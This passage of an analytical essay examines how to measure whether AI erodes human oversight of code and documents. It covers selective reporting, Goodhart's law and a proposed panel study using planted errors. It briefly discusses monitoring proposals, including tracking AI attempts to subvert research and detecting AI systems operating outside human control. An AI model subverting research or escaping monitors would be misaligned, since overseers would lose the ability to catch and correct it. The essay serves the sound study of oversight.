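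No one has the data to run that check across all six indicators. AI-written comments, AI-led research and the volume of code probably overlap heavily. Unaided skill probably overlaps least with the others, since the results of an experiment that assigns AI at random don't depend on how fast AI use is growing elsewhere.

### Who produces the numbers

The figures about the organisations that matter most are the hardest to check. Anyone can recount pull requests on GitHub, but most of those records come from open-source projects. Anthropic's figures on its agents cover a leading developer, but only Anthropic can recalculate them.

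Developers have conflicting motives, so their figures could be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They also expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and recruitment, and perhaps to leave out weak ones.

Selective publication can make a true figure nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a company tracks five independent measures of its oversight. Each has a 70% chance of looking good if oversight is healthy and a 30% chance if it has weakened. If the company names one measure in advance and it looks good, the likelihood ratio in favour of healthy oversight is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If the company instead waits for the results and publishes one that looks good, it will have at least one to publish 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) even if oversight has weakened, and almost always if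 oversight is healthy. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2.

Chan and colleagues propose that outside organisations corroborate companies' results or collect the data themselves with standard methods. For sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals published. That might persuade companies to take part, but totals could conceal a serious failure. If two developers catch 90% of planted sabotage and a third catches 30%, the average is 70%, the same as if all three caught 70%.

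### When an indicator becomes a target

Publishing an indicator can also give people a reason to improve the number without improving what it measures. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once people use them for control.

England's health service is a well-documented example. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the annual star ratings that the government introduced in 2001. The ratings drew on about 50 targets, and managers whose organisations did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. By March 2003, almost no one in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of waiting patients had been waiting that long.

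Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and nobody audited it systematically. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them below the eight-minute target. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

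Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real. Some of it probably was, since the National Audit Office found that shorter waits in emergency departments had made patients more satisfied. So the ratings may not have been a mistake, but nobody could tell from the official numbers whether they had worked.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail under this kind of pressure, all of which could affect a target for human review of code.

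| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks good luck | The teams that catch the most bugs one quarter do worse the next |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Beyond a certain number, extra comments are about spacing, not bugs |
| Causal | Acting on the number breaks its link with the goal | A company requires a comment on every change, so comments stop being a sign of attention |
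| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Managers send easy changes to people and hard ones to AI |

Optimizing for a measure can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and proves that the difference depends on how common it is for the measure and the goal to diverge by a very large amount. For example, a review target is useless if it makes people click "approve" without reading, and it makes the company less safe if the clicking also takes time away from the few changes that could do serious damage.

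Keeping indicators secret would make them harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to judge. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) makes a similar point about the metrics that AI systems optimise, which can become easier to game once disclosed but are an essential part of any description of how a system works. For oversight, a sensible compromise would be to publish the method and the results but keep the test items secret. If a company knows that an outsider will plant errors somewhere in its code but can't guess what they look like, it can prepare only by checking the code properly.

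### A study that could identify the cause

A better study would measure the same panel of organisations repeatedly. There are too few AI regulators and leading developers to fill the panel, so it would also need other teams that check complicated documents or code, such as permit offices, medicines regulators and reviewers at ordinary software companies. Forty teams might be enough, half with heavy exposure to AI and half with little.

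The less exposed teams should be as similar to the others as possible. Bevan and Hood could compare England with the rest of the UK because all four countries had similar health services and only England had star ratings. Researchers could look for two neighbouring states, one that lets its permit office use AI and one that forbids it. They would also have to measure what share of each office's filings is written by AI.

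Major model releases provide useful dates for the comparison, because an office chooses when to adopt AI but not when OpenAI releases a model. Researchers would record each team's exposure before a release and track its accuracy for at least a year beforehand. If accuracy was already diverging between the more and less exposed teams, the release did not start the divergence. Releases are frequent, so researchers would need to write down in advance how they will decide which ones count as major. Otherwise they could pick the releases that happened to precede a decline.

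To measure accuracy, an independent body would plant errors at random in the files that each team receives. It would keep a list of them and remove any that staff missed before they could do harm. The result splits into two parts:

share of planted errors caught = share of files checked × share of errors caught in those files.

In the office whose filings jumped from 80 to 300 a week, the share of files checked fell to a third, which cut the share of errors caught from 90% to 30%. Weaker checking then reduced the share caught to 23%. For real defects, the drop can't be divided between these two causes because nobody knows how many defects there were to begin with.

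Researchers would choose three main outcomes before the study began: the share of files that staff check, the share of errors they catch in those files with their usual tools, and the share they catch when they work without AI. They would publish all three, whatever the results. For each outcome, the estimated effect of AI would be the difference between the two groups' changes.

If teams catch about 85% of errors, a study would need roughly 625 planted errors per group before the release and another 625 after it to detect an eight-point effect four times out of five. With 20 teams in each group, that is about 31 errors per team in each period. The study would need more if some teams' catch rates changed much more than others' for reasons unrelated to the release.

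Staff who know about the study may check more carefully than usual, but this wouldn't bias the comparison if both groups reacted equally. If researchers used AI to write the planted errors, an AI reviewer might find them unusually easy or hard to spot, so people with experience of real mistakes in each field should write at least some of them.

### Which results would count

The outcomes distinguish several claims that the existing indicators tend to mix together.

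| Change in heavily exposed teams, compared with less exposed teams | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Catch fewer errors per checked file, even with their usual tools | AI is reducing oversight capacity |
| Check a smaller share of files, with accuracy unchanged | AI is widening the oversight gap through volume |
| Catch fewer errors without AI but more with it | People are losing skill, but capacity is growing as long as the tools work |
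| Catch more errors with AI and as many without it | AI is strengthening oversight |
| No difference on any outcome | Evidence against the causal claim, if the study is precise |

The strongest evidence that AI is weakening institutions would be teams becoming less accurate with their usual AI tools. If they also did worse than before without AI, a likely reason would be lost skill. If they did as well as before without it, they might be trusting poor suggestions from the tools.

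A decline of the same size in both groups would count against AI as the main cause, even if it was steep. So would a decline in the exposed teams that began well before they had much contact with AI. A finding of no difference would count against the causal claim only if the range of uncertainty was narrow enough to rule out, for example, a fall of more than three points. A study that couldn't rule out a fall of 15 points would hardly change anyone's mind.

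Even after a clear positive result, the panel would have to continue through several releases, because skills may take years to fade. Such a result would also show only that AI harms oversight, not that AI makes the technical and institutional premises true together.

### Existing proposals for monitoring

Governments could begin collecting data before anyone could set up the panel, but most existing proposals would measure something other than oversight capacity. Chan and colleagues recommend four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. They classify none of the four as a measure of oversight capacity. They expect the metric that tracks the gap most directly, defects by level of review, to require the most effort from companies.

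*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international network to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. The network would rely mainly on publicly available information and on funding from outside the industry. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 unnamed experts and list 12 kinds of observable traces. One of these, changes in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, is closely related to institutional decline. They rate its feasibility as high and its value for detection as medium.

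Those records would be especially useful to the panel study because they show when an agency bought AI tools and how much it spent on them, but they would rarely show whether its staff became better or worse at checking.

Bollinger and colleagues also report that people oversee agents less carefully as the agents prove useful. Staff read the output less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This fits the fall in attention to code, and it supports their advice to monitor how people respond to agents as well as what agents do. But the evidence comes from interviews, so it cannot show how common the problem is. They also wrote in June 2026 that there was no confirmed incident on which to test their framework. Researchers can now test it on the attack on Hugging Face, which happened the following month.

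Sahoo proposes indicators for government itself, including how long policy experts stay in their jobs, how often officials challenge AI recommendations, and how much longer people take to decide than AI does. Personnel records would make it easy to track how long experts stay, but changes in that measure have the same alternative explanations as changes in staffing. A falling rate of challenges could mean that officials had become passive or that the recommendations had improved.

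The comparison of decision times has a worse flaw, because it can change even when people don't. If officials take ten days and an AI system takes an hour, the ratio is 240. If the next system takes a minute, the ratio rises to 14,400, although the officials are no less capable. Sahoo's estimates of how fast skills decay would also make a poor benchmark. One of their sources, the 2009 paper *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about a different kind of memory, which, according to the title, does not decay with time.

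### Whether waiting for proof takes too long

The most serious objection to these measurements is that the results may come too late to inform the decisions they were meant for. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics track automation that has already happened, so there may be little time to act once a worrying trend appears. Bollinger and colleagues add that outsiders can observe less when agents run on an organisation's own machines instead of in the cloud, which makes later monitoring harder. A panel study would need a year of measurements before a release and probably another year after it, which could be too slow if AI progresses as fast as many pessimists expect.

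The objection is right that many precautions don't require proof. Suppose regular practice without AI takes a safety team one unit of effort, and would prevent ten units of harm if AI is eroding the team's skill. The practice is worthwhile if the chance of erosion is above 10%, so someone who puts it at 30% has no reason to wait for more evidence. But a precaution that takes six units of effort and would prevent the same harm is worthwhile only above 60%. Better evidence could change the decision about such demanding measures.

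Acting on the wrong diagnosis can also make oversight worse. If an office misses errors because it receives too many files, banning its AI tools may leave more files unread. Extra staff, independent checks of detection rates and regular practice without AI are safer choices because they would help whether the cause was AI, competition or a budget cut.

A strong reason to start measuring now is that researchers can't go back and test how well a team worked before it relied on AI. Teams with little exposure to AI are also likely to become harder to find. Planting a few dozen errors in each team's files this year, and counting how many the team catches, would provide a baseline even if the rest of the study were still undecided.

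Organisations could also agree in advance to act on early results. For example, a developer could commit to restoring human review of its safety tests if its heavily exposed teams fell ten points behind the others after two releases in a row. Chance variation would sometimes trigger such a rule, but the developer could easily stop any extra review that proved unnecessary.
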